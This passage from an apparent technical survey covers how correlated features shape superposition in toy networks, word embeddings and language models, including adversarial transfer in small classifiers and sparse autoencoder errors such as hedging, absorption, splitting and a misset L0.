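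Models can also merge features because training has not found the best solution. Some of the hexagon runs ended with collapsed pairs, which Elhage and colleagues attribute to a failure of optimisation. In another experiment, a model with three dimensions and two correlated sets of three features first learned a solution based on principal components and only later separated the features. They ended up as an octahedron, with three antipodal pairs that each contain one feature from each set. Other runs reached the same shape by different routes. A trained model may therefore have merged two features because this is the best use of its dimensions, or because merging was an intermediate stage of training that it never got past. Sparse autoencoders can also merge correlated features, which makes a merged latent even harder to interpret.

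### Importance that depends on context

Two features can be independent but matter at different times. Suppose a language model reads comedies and tragedies. Repetition and exclamation marks are equally common in both, but detecting repetition helps only with comedies, and detecting exclamation marks only with tragedies. One might expect these features to share a dimension easily, as anticorrelated features do, because the model never needs both at once.

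A member of the forum LessWrong tested this idea with 20 independent features and ten dimensions. Half of the features counted towards the loss only in comedies and the other half only in tragedies. The trained models looked much like ones in which every feature had a fixed importance, with no sign that features from different groups were especially likely to share directions. Features from different groups did share directions when the experimenter instead set each group's values to zero in the context where that group didn't count towards the loss.

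This is because an unimportant feature still interferes with important ones. Suppose repetition and exclamation marks form an antipodal pair and a comedy contains both. The model's error on the exclamation marks matters little, but they still cancel the repetition signal, which is important.

The expected loss shows that this result is inevitable. If c is the context and I_i(c) is the importance of feature i in that context, then

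E[ Σ_i I_i(c) (x_i − x'_i)² ] = Σ_i E[I_i(c)] · E[(x_i − x'_i)²]

The two expectations separate because the context is independent of the feature values, and the model's output depends only on those values. Only each feature's average importance remains, so the best solution is the same as with fixed importances.

Recoding the features restores the benefit of sharing. Replace "repetition" with "repetition in a comedy" and "exclamation mark" with "exclamation mark in a tragedy". The new features are never active together, so the model can store them in opposite directions without errors. Suppose each original feature is an on-off feature active on 10 percent of inputs, and half of the inputs are comedies. With one dimension, the average loss is:

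- 0.05 if the model stores only one of the original features,
- 0.01 if it stores the original features as an antipodal pair, and
- 0 if it stores the recoded features as an antipodal pair.

The experimenter recoded all 20 features in this way, and the trained model shared more directions and had a lower loss.

However, recoding gives the model new information. As the experimenter, james__p, acknowledges in *All of james__p's Comments + Replies*, the original toy inputs don't contain enough information to work out the context. A language model could usually tell a comedy from a tragedy, so it might learn context-specific features to pack them more tightly. That is only a conjecture, since the experiment supplied the recoded features and did not test whether a network would learn them. A network that needed to detect repetition in both contexts would also have to store two features instead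 of one.

### Similar arrangements in separately trained models

Elhage and colleagues considered whether researchers could identify polysemantic neurons by comparing models. If each model grouped features at random, a neuron that responded to the same combination of features in every model would probably represent something real. Correlations between features undermine this test because they can lead separately trained models to group the same features together.

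Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured how strong this effect is. Their networks received several pieces of evidence for each of a number of classes and had to report the class with the most evidence. A linear layer with fewer dimensions than classes forced the class directions to overlap. They generated the inputs in three ways:

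- **Uncorrelated.** Each piece of evidence is active independently.
- **Paired.** Each input for one class is active whenever its partner in another class is.
- **Global.** The classes form a cycle, and a random position on the cycle determines how likely each class's inputs are to be active. Neighbouring classes therefore tend to be active together.

For each condition, they trained ten models from different random starting points and calculated the overlap between each pair of class directions in each model. They then correlated these overlaps between models. A correlation of 1 means two models have the same pattern of overlaps, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other.

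| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The paired classes usually ended up at right angles, as in the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, but the rest of the arrangement could vary. This may explain why the paired scores fall in larger models. Partners make up 3 of the 15 possible pairs with six classes, but only 45 of 4,005 with 90 classes. Global correlations affect every class and fix their order around the cycle. The statistical tests treat the 45 comparisons among ten models as independent, which they are not, but the difference between the global and uncorrelated conditions is too large for this to matter much.

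These similarities affect adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. An attack made for one model often works on another, and Elhage and colleagues had suggested that shared correlations in the data might be part of the reason. Stevinson and colleagues derived the most efficient attack in their linear network. To make the network favour class k over class j, the attacker should change each input i in proportion to

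v_i · (w_k − w_j)

Here v_i is the direction along which the network stores input i, and w_k and w_j are the directions it uses to read out the two classes. With six classes and two dimensions, attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with those predicted by this formula.

An attack also changes the evidence for classes other than j and k if their directions overlap with the difference between w_k and w_j. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker wants the model to classify an input from class 1 as class 2. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), the formula gives 0, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If the direction is (0.71, −0.71) instead, the formula gives −1.41, so the attack reduces that evidence substantially. An attack designed for the first model therefore differs from the best attack on the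 second.

The formula depends only on dot products, so rotating all the directions together doesn't change the best attack. Models with the same pattern of overlaps should therefore have the same weaknesses. In the experiments, 5 percent of attacks transferred between models trained on uncorrelated data, 33 percent with paired correlations, and 98 percent with global correlations. This is good evidence that correlations can make attacks transfer in these small networks. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the directions were at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that superposition is necessary for adversarial examples, and large networks probably have other weaknesses.

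They also found similar arrangements in image classifiers. When they squeezed the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image dataset into two dimensions, the overlaps had a correlation of 0.99 between training runs. Co-occurrence can't explain this directly, because each image belongs to only one class. They suggest the arrangement instead reflects which classes are hard for the network to tell apart, such as cats and dogs. To test this, they fine-tuned a network already trained on 14 million other images until it made almost no errors on CIFAR-10. The classes were then almost evenly spaced, and their order varied randomly from run to run.

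## Correlation in natural text: when interference helps

The correlated features in the toy experiments come in pairs, sets or a single cycle, but correlations between words in natural text are less orderly. A passage that mentions December is more likely to mention January, Christmas and snow, and each of those words is correlated with others. Most of these correlations are weak, but there are very many of them.

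Weak correlations add up when many features share them. Suppose n features have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Their first principal component, which is proportional to their sum, has 1 + 0.1(n − 1) times the variance of a single feature, and every other component has 0.9 times. With two features, the first component has 1.1 times the variance of one feature, so storing it is hardly better than storing one feature. With 100 features, it has 10.9 times, so one dimension can capture as much variance as about 11 separate features.

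The covariance matrix has one entry for each pair of features, and its rank is the number of principal components with nonzero variance. In text, unlike in the paired data that Elhage and colleagues used, a fairly small number of components account for most of the variance, so the covariance matrix is close to low-rank.

### The bag-of-words experiment

To study such correlations while still knowing the true features, Prieto and colleagues trained the toy autoencoder on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. They discarded very common words, such as prepositions, and used the 10,000 most frequent remaining words as features. Each sample covers 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs), and a feature is 1 if its word appears anywhere in them and 0 otherwise. This "bag of words" representation ignores word order and repetition.

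This gave 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation. WikiText-103 has only about 100 million words, so the samples must overlap heavily. If overlapping samples ended up in both sets, the validation scores would be somewhat inflated.

The model is the autoencoder with a ReLU described earlier, with equal importance for every word and between 200 and 1,000 dimensions in the main examples. A version without the ReLU provides a baseline. Prieto and colleagues score each feature by the share of its variance that a decoder recovers:

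R²_i = 1 − (average of (x_i − x'_i)²) / (variance of x_i)

They then define superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other feature's direction, and some decoder must recover every feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can reach this threshold, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. The linear decoder may use different directions from the encoder. An antipodal pair of rare, independent features is in non-linear superposition when ε is small.

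### When interference is proportional to the signal

Linear superposition of more features than dimensions may seem impossible, since a linear readout of independent features always has some interference. It becomes possible when the features are correlated strongly enough. Consider the autoencoder without a ReLU, and measure each feature from its average, which the biases allow. The best W^T W is then the projection onto the top m principal components. If the covariance has rank m or less, every input already lies in the space those components span, so the projection leaves it unchanged:

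W^T W x = x

Row i of this equation is

‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j = x_i

The sum is the interference on feature i. Moving the first term to the other side gives

interference on feature i = (1 − ‖w_i‖²) x_i

The interference supplies exactly the part of the feature that the feature's own direction leaves out. It never opposes the signal, because the diagonal entries of a projection lie between 0 and 1.

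An idealised version of the months shows how this works. Suppose each passage has a time of year, and each month's value, measured from its average, is the cosine of the angle between that month and the time of year. All 12 values depend on two numbers, the sine and cosine of the time of year, so the covariance has rank 2. The best two-dimensional model puts the months around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. For a passage set in January, the January feature has the value 1. Its own direction contributes 0.17 to the readout, and the other 11 months contribute 0.83. February and December add 0.125 each. July adds 0.17 because its value is −1 and its direction is opposite January's.

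Real covariance matrices are only approximately low-rank, so the interference is (1 − ‖w_i‖²) x_i minus a residual from the components that the model discards. The residual can produce false outputs for absent words. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these false outputs, so a single model can use helpful interference and filter out much of the harmful part.

### Why weight decay favours low-rank solutions

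Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is also the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. A model that stores all n features and relies on the ReLU to remove interference needs each direction to have a length of about 1, so the sum is about n. A low-rank projection onto m components has a sum of exactly m, because m of its eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the projection's penalty is about 50 times smaller.

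Weight decay alone is not enough to produce helpful interference. A model that gives m words a dimension each and drops all the others is also a projection, and its weights also have a sum of m. The data determine which projection reconstructs best. When features are independent, the best projection drops words, which fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that strong weight decay left their toy models with about one feature per dimension. When features are correlated, m shared components account for more variance than m single words. Weight decay therefore discourages filtering in both cases, and correlation determines whether the model drops words or represents shared components instead.

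### Clusters, months and the Beatles

With 200 dimensions, similar kinds of words had similar directions. Prieto and colleagues plotted the directions with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional points in two dimensions that is designed to keep neighbours together. Verbs, proper names and sports terms formed separate clusters, and the science cluster had smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared weights. Two other plotting methods also showed clusters. However, the evidence is mostly visual, and such plots can make groups look more distinct than they are.

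Even words that the model barely represented, with an R² below 0.3, still clustered by meaning. The model seems to place such a word according to the words it usually appears with, without having the capacity to represent what distinguishes it. A sensible-looking map of features is therefore weak evidence that a layer stores each of them accurately.

A ReLU model with 1,000 dimensions learned directions for the 12 months that formed a circle. Principal component analysis of the month features alone already gives a circle, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two month directions were at right angles, so they meet the definition of linear superposition. The directions for seasonal words pointed towards the matching months, and "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". In a passage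 that named all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

A more direct test of whether interference helps compares a word's reconstruction in context with its reconstruction when it is the only active feature. If interference were noise, the word should be reconstructed best on its own. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on real passages but close to zero alone. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the validation samples containing "Beatles". "Christmas" was reconstructed as only 0.2 on its own, and context also helped in 81 percent of samples. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure that appears with words such as "barometric", context helped in every sample.

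The negative bias explains part of the gap. Suppose "Beatles" contributes 0.5 to its own readout, related words contribute another 0.5, and the bias is −0.5. The output is then:

- 0 if "Beatles" appears alone,
- 0 if only the related words appear, and
- 0.5 if both appear.

The bias prevents false positives in passages about other musicians, but it also erases the word when it has no support. Because a lone word is reconstructed too small, any positive interference improves the result, even if that interference is random. But random interference should be positive, and therefore help, in only about half of the samples. The 81 percent figure is therefore good evidence that the interference tends to have the same sign as the signal.

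### How many words benefit

Prieto and colleagues used an R² threshold of 0.5 to classify words in a model with 800 dimensions. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. Presumably, neither decoder recovered the remaining 5,405 words well enough to meet the threshold.

These counts establish that most of the words the model recovers need the ReLU, but they don't show how many words benefit from interference. A frequent word that has a dimension almost to itself is easy to read linearly, and it satisfies the first condition as long as its direction overlaps slightly with another. Some of the 522 words may be like this. Conversely, "Beatles" benefits from its context even though the ReLU has to remove false positives. The threshold is also lenient, since a linear decoder reaches exactly 0.5 on an antipodal pair of independent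 on-off features.

As a layer gets wider, the structure disappears, but not for all words at once. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals, measuring how much the directions within each group overlapped. In narrow models, both groups were arranged in order. As the width grew, the directions for the months moved towards right angles first, while the numerals stayed in order. The months are more common, so errors on them add more to the loss, and the model gives them separate dimensions at a smaller width. The circle of months therefore results from compression, as it does in the synthetic cycle of 12 features.

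With longer text samples, fewer principal components explained 95 percent of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU model's output. But longer samples also contain more active words, and greater density pushed the earlier toy models towards principal components even when the correlations stayed the same. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of correlation from that of density. Samples of twenty records are long, so they probably make linear superposition look more common than it would be for single sentences.

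The main patterns don't depend on Wikipedia. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and calendar circles in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using samples of ten records. A small transformer trained to report which words had appeared so far also had both, but that task is close to the original one and so is only a modest step towards a language model. They describe their set-up as intentionally simple. It does not capture the richness of a language model's representations, and they have yet to extend the analysis to autoencoders whose decoder has its own weights.

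### Geometry from word counts

Research on word embeddings had linked geometry to co-occurrence long before this experiment. The program word2vec learns a vector for each word by distinguishing pairs of words that appear near each other from randomly drawn pairs. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* what the dot products of those vectors converge to, if there are enough dimensions to set each one freely. For one pair of words with dot product s, training maximises

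a ln σ(s) + b ln σ(−s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Here a is how often the two words appear together, and b is k times how often they would do so by chance, with k random pairs drawn for every real one. The slope is zero when a σ(−s) = b σ(s), which gives e^s = a/b. The best dot product is therefore

s = ln( P_ij / (P_i P_j) ) − ln k

where P_ij is the probability of the pair and P_i and P_j are those of the two words. The first term is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For words that appear together ten times as often as chance, with k = 5, the dot product is ln 2, or 0.69.

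In practice there are far fewer dimensions than words, so word2vec can only approximate this table. The result by Levy and Goldberg doesn't determine which approximation it learns. Ordinary least squares is a poor guess, because PMI is minus infinity for words that never appear together and very negative for those that rarely do, and fitting these entries wastes capacity. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the word2vec loss with a close approximation that they could solve. The table it fits has the entries

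M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ( ½ (P_ij + P_i P_j) )

The table's entries are close to PMI when a pair of words occurs together about as often as chance predicts, but they always lie between −2 and 2. The model learns the table's leading eigenvectors one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue, until it runs out of dimensions. The first three corresponded to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. On a standard test of analogies, vectors computed directly from the table scored 66.3 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for word2vec and 8.4 percent for least squares on PMI. The theory assumes that each word has a single vector, whereas word2vec normally learns two, and it requires a particular weighting of word pairs.

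The numerator of M_ij has the same form as the covariance of two on-off features. Both word2vec and the linear autoencoder therefore keep the leading components of a co-occurrence table, but they scale it differently. Suppose two words each appear in 10 percent of samples, two others each appear in 0.1 percent, and the words in each pair occur together twice as often as expected by chance. The two pairs have equal entries in M, but the covariance of the common pair is 10,000 times larger. Word frequency should therefore affect the geometry much more in the bag-of-words model than in word2vec.

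### Analogies, circles and trees

Different patterns of co-occurrence lead to different shapes. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) assumes that words have yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, which affect co-occurrence independently. If two words differ in one attribute, the ratio of their probabilities of appearing with any given third word depends only on that attribute, so it is the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman". Taking logarithms turns these equal ratios into equal differences, which the analogy "king − man + woman = queen" requires.

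Circles come from attributes that vary continuously. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together depends roughly on the gap between them. Each row of the co-occurrence table is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines. The slowest wave, with one cycle per year, has the largest eigenvalue in their model, and its sine and cosine place the months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples, which may explain why Prieto and colleagues saw the circle of months undulate in a third dimension. For historical years, which don't wrap around, the same theory predicts an open curve.

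Surprisingly, the circle doesn't depend on the months appearing together. The researchers deleted all the month–month entries from a table for 25,000 words and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors. The months, excluding "May" because it is also a verb, still formed a circle in the right order. The circle remained because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The eigenvalues of the seasonal components grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries. As in the example with 100 weakly correlated features, the structure comes from the whole group. The co-activation probability q of two features is therefore not enough to predict the angle between them, since two words that never appear together can still have similar directions if they appear with the same other words.

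In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) applied the same approach to categories. They found that words appear together less often the further apart they are in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. If this decline holds throughout a symmetrical tree, the leading eigenvectors that separate branches will separate the broad ones before the finer ones. In their example, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Reducing the number of dimensions in a vector should therefore erase the difference between a daisy and a poppy long before the difference between a daisy and an owl. They found the predicted pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B.

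*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the idea by deriving concepts as principal components of the training data for a simplified model that predicts the next word, and *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends it to more general symmetries. Together, these theories make it likely that much of the geometry in language models comes from simple word statistics. They don't fully explain how a language model handles a word, because a word embedding is fixed while a language model's representation depends on the context. For example, when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle of months became rounder from layer to layer. The theories also include nothing like the ReLU, so they describe which components a model keeps but not how it might store extra features by filtering.

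### Where interference is still noise

The low-rank solution relies on correlations between features, so it doesn't help when features are uncorrelated. Shi and colleagues show that for n uncorrelated features with equal variance, any linear readout from m dimensions leaves a total error of at least n − m times that variance. With 10,000 such features and 1,000 dimensions, a linear readout loses at least 90 percent of the variance. Only a non-linear decoder can do much better, and it does so by filtering out interference, as in the antipodal pairs and pentagons. The same applies to the part of text that the leading components leave out. The clearest case is rare words that regularly occur with few other words, since context offers little help in reconstructing them.

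Whether an overlap between two features is harmful depends on how often they are active together as well as on their directions. Suppose two on-off features have an overlap of 0.3. If they are independent and the second is active on 1 percent of inputs, it adds an average of 0.003 to the first feature's readout whether the first is present or not. If the second is active on half of the inputs that contain the first and on 1 percent of the others, it adds an average of 0.15 when the first is present and 0.003 when it is absent. In this second case, the same overlap provides useful evidence that the first feature is present. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes measuring interference from both the directions and the activation statistics, and notes that researchers nearly always use the directions alone.

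Helpful interference also depends on the correlations staying the same. A model that reconstructs a word largely from the words that usually appear with it is partly inferring that the word is present, and this inference fails when those other words are missing. The bag-of-words model reconstructed "mbar" well among other weather terms but could not reconstruct it in an unusual context.

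## How correlation and sparsity distort the features that sparse autoencoders find

Researchers usually treat autoencoder latents as a language model's features, so a latent that mixes two features, or doesn't activate when its feature is present, distorts their measurements of frequency, importance and correlation. Several of these errors persist even with more training data because they lower the autoencoder's loss.

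### Hedging

An autoencoder with fewer latents than there are features has to leave some features out. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that if a missing feature is correlated with one that has a latent, that latent includes part of the missing feature. They call this hedging.

Their simplest experiments use two features with perpendicular directions, each with value 1 when active, and an autoencoder with a single latent. Ideally the latent would represent the first feature, which is active on 25 percent of inputs, and ignore the second. A short calculation shows why squared error favours something else. Suppose the latent fires exactly when the first feature is active. The best bias is then the average activation vector when the latent is off, and the best direction for the latent is the difference between the averages when it is on and off:

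w_1 + [P(second active | first active) − P(second active | first inactive)] w_2

The bracket is zero if the features are independent, and otherwise has the sign of their correlation.

| Relation | Second active when first is | Second active when first isn't | Calculated amount of w_2 | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | First feature only |
| Second implies first | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | About a quarter as much of the second as of the first |
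| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | Some of the second, if the L1 penalty is low |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | A negative amount of the second |

In the independent case, the decoder's bias learned the second feature with a length of 0.2, as the calculation predicts. When Chanin and colleagues repeated the positively and negatively correlated cases with two latents, the autoencoder recovered both features exactly. Hedging therefore requires both correlated features and too few latents.

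A stronger L1 penalty helps separate two features only when they are positively correlated and the second sometimes appears without the first. In that case, a latent that responds partly to the second feature also fires when that feature appears alone, which adds to the penalty. With a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.001, the latent represented only the first feature. If the second feature implies the first, it never appears alone, so mixing it in causes no extra firing. A negative component of the second feature causes no extra firing either, so a higher penalty doesn't remove the mixture in either case.

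Hedging also pays when the first feature usually appears alone. Suppose it does so on 30 percent of inputs and appears with the second on another 10 percent. Take an autoencoder without biases that reads and writes along the same unit vector, and tilt that vector by an angle θ from w_1 towards w_2. The expected squared error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

For small angles, the first term grows as 0.3θ² while the second falls by 0.2θ, so a slight tilt always reduces the error. The error is lowest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.070 instead of 0.100. The arithmetic is similar to that of a network merging two correlated features, but here the network has kept the features apart and only the autoencoder mixes them.

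### Measuring hedging in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues detect hedging by adding latents. They train an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, make an extended version with 64 extra latents, and train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens. If an old latent had hedged on a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that component. Let δ_i be the difference between the decoder directions of old latent i in the two versions. The hedging degree is

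h = average over i of ( ‖δ_i projected onto the new latents‖ − ‖δ_i projected onto 64 random directions‖ )

The second term accounts for the overlap that changes would have with any 64 directions by chance. They use the decoder because absorption, described below, mainly changes the encoder of the older latent.

Among autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, and no autoencoder reached a hedging degree of zero. The layer and the number of active latents had much smaller effects. In one example, a single latent was added to an autoencoder with 8,192, and it came to respond to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets.

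The trend with width is better evidence of hedging than the score's failure to reach zero. Even without hedging, new latents and ordinary training changes could overlap more than random directions do, because both probably favour directions in which the activations vary a lot. The score also rises with the number of latents added, up to about 250, so it is useful for comparing autoencoders but doesn't measure what share of a latent is wrong.

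### Absorption

Adding latents reduces hedging but makes a different error more likely. Suppose "dog" is active on 10 percent of inputs and "spaniel" on 2 percent, always together with "dog". The two features have perpendicular directions, and each has the value 1 when active. An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct the activations perfectly in two ways.

The obvious way for a sparse autoencoder to represent "dog" and "spaniel" is to use one latent for each feature. Alternatively, the "dog" latent can read "dog" minus "spaniel", so it is 1 for other dogs and 0 for spaniels. The second latent then writes the combined direction (w_dog + w_spaniel)/√2 with a value of √2 whenever a spaniel appears.

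| | One latent per feature | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Latents active for a spaniel | 2 | 1 |
| Average L0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Average L1 | 0.12 | 0.108 |
| Frequency of the "dog" latent | 10% | 8% |

The two solutions have the same squared error, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favors it. *A is for Absorption* (2024) named this effect absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the general feature. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for cities in the United States that doesn't fire on New York or Detroit, which have their own latents. The exceptions are easy to miss because every example on which the general latent fires fits its label.

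*A is for Absorption* tests for absorption in Gemma Scope, a set of open autoencoders for Gemma 2 models, using the first letter of each word. Chanin and colleagues describe a later version of the test. It detects words where a linear probe identifies the first letter correctly, the main latents for that letter don't fire, and another latent with a component along the probe's direction fires instead. Wider and sparser autoencoders had higher rates of absorption.

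| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss responsible | Squared error | Sparsity penalty |
| Relation required | Any correlation | One feature implies the other |
| Latents for the two features | One | Two |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder and decoder both mix in the other feature | Only the encoder changes |
| Gets worse as the autoencoder becomes | Narrower | Wider |

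Choosing a different width therefore exchanges one error for the other.

### Splitting

In a wider autoencoder, more specific latents may also replace a general one. For example, *A is for Absorption* describes a "math" latent that splits into "algebra" and "geometry". The paper measures splitting by training a probe limited to k latents and checking whether a larger k helps. For words beginning with L, the probe improved sharply with two latents instead of one, so at least two latents share that concept, while for N the second latent made little difference. Sparser autoencoders split features more often.

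Both coarse and fine latents can be useful, but when a feature splits, a researcher who treats one of the resulting latents as the whole feature will mismeasure it. Absorption is harder to correct, because combining the latents that obviously relate to the feature still misses the inputs on which a seemingly unrelated latent represents the feature instead.

### When the number of active latents is wrong

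Even an autoencoder with a latent for every feature mixes features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five perpendicular features, each active on 40 percent of inputs, so that two are active on average. They used BatchTopK autoencoders, which fix the average number of active latents (L0) but let the number vary between inputs. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features exactly.

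They then started an autoencoder from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, training mixed some of that feature into each of the other four's latents. When the correlation was negative, those latents gained a negative component of the feature, and with no correlation they did not mix it in. Negative components are especially worrying in language, where most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

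In a larger model with 50 features, of which 11 are active on average, an L0 of 5 damaged every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which in this case would make the wrong features look better than the correct ones.

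Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true features are not even a local minimum when L0 is too low. Suppose features i and j are both active with values m_i and m_j, but only latent i makes the selection. Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε changes the squared error by

−2 ε m_i m_j

to first order. On all other inputs, the tilt costs only an amount proportional to ε². As long as such collisions happen at all, some tilt reduces the average error.

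The proof omits biases and predicts a positive mixture even for independent or negatively correlated features. The trained autoencoders behaved differently in both cases, probably for the same reason as in the single-latent experiments. A bias can supply the average value of a missing feature, so mixing only helps reconstruct departures from that average.

The damage is also hard to repair later in training. An autoencoder whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many wrong features at the end, while one whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the correct features.

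To find a suitable L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. This average rises when latents mix features. If two latents for perpendicular features each contain a component of 0.3 from the same third feature, their similarity becomes 0.09, whereas random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.02. In the toy models, the average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and the smaller model Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and small probes built on the latents worked best at about the same point. Most open autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

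The check is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. It also assumes that the true directions are close to perpendicular. In the bag-of-words experiments by Prieto and colleagues, the network gave correlated words similar directions. When that happens, the dictionary with the least overlap isn't necessarily the most accurate. A single L0 also may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma appeared cleaner than at 200, while others appeared more mixed.

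### Nested and reweighted autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent absorption. Training requires the first 128 latents, say, to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. If an early "dog" latent does not activate on spaniels, the small dictionary reconstructs spaniels badly because it does not include the later "spaniel" latent. But the small dictionaries are narrow autoencoders, so they hedge, mixing components of correlated features into a single latent.

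Hedging adds the specific feature to the encoder of a general latent, and absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. When the specific features were active on 2, 20 and 50 percent of the general feature's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise still caused slight hedging on the most common specific feature and slight absorption of the general feature into the rarest.

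On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with five nested dictionaries, giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These autoencoders beat both ordinary and equally weighted Matryoshka autoencoders on sparse probing, on splitting, and on a test of whether removing a few latents damages only one concept. On a closely related test, which removes a spurious concept from a classifier, putting more weight on the inner dictionaries worked better. They can't fully explain why the two tests gave different results.

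Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reweight the activation's coordinates instead. They start from the observation that an autoencoder can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still get the features wrong. Suppose a network stores one feature in its own dimension and two others as an antipodal pair, pointing in opposite directions along a second dimension. If the three features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder that has learned the correct directions returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now looks weaker than the first, and the third has vanished, although the reconstruction error is zero. They prove that full recovery is guaranteed as the features become extremely sparse, because features that share a dimension are then almost never active together.

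Their remedy gives less weight to coordinates that carry several features, and they report that this produces more interpretable latents. It can't undo the collision in the example, because values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. The weights are also harder to justify in the residual stream, because they apply to individual coordinates and the axes there have no special meaning.

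### Benchmarks with known features

Toy models with five or fifty features do not show which of these errors matter at a realistic scale. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The most common features fire hundreds of times as often as the rarest. About two-thirds of all the features belong to trees in which a more specific feature can fire only if its parent does, and siblings never fire together. Weaker random correlations link features across the whole set.

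They trained several kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 latents and matched each latent to the most similar true feature. They scored how well each latent predicts when its feature occurs using F1, which combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. Matryoshka autoencoders scored best, at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activations.

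Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, gave the best reconstructions but learned poor latents. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved their reconstructions but worsened their recovery of the features, presumably because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

Stronger random correlations generally improved reconstruction while slightly lowering F1, as expected from hedging. The effect was small compared with packing the features more tightly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the feature trees, an extreme form of correlation, hide the effect of the weaker random correlations.

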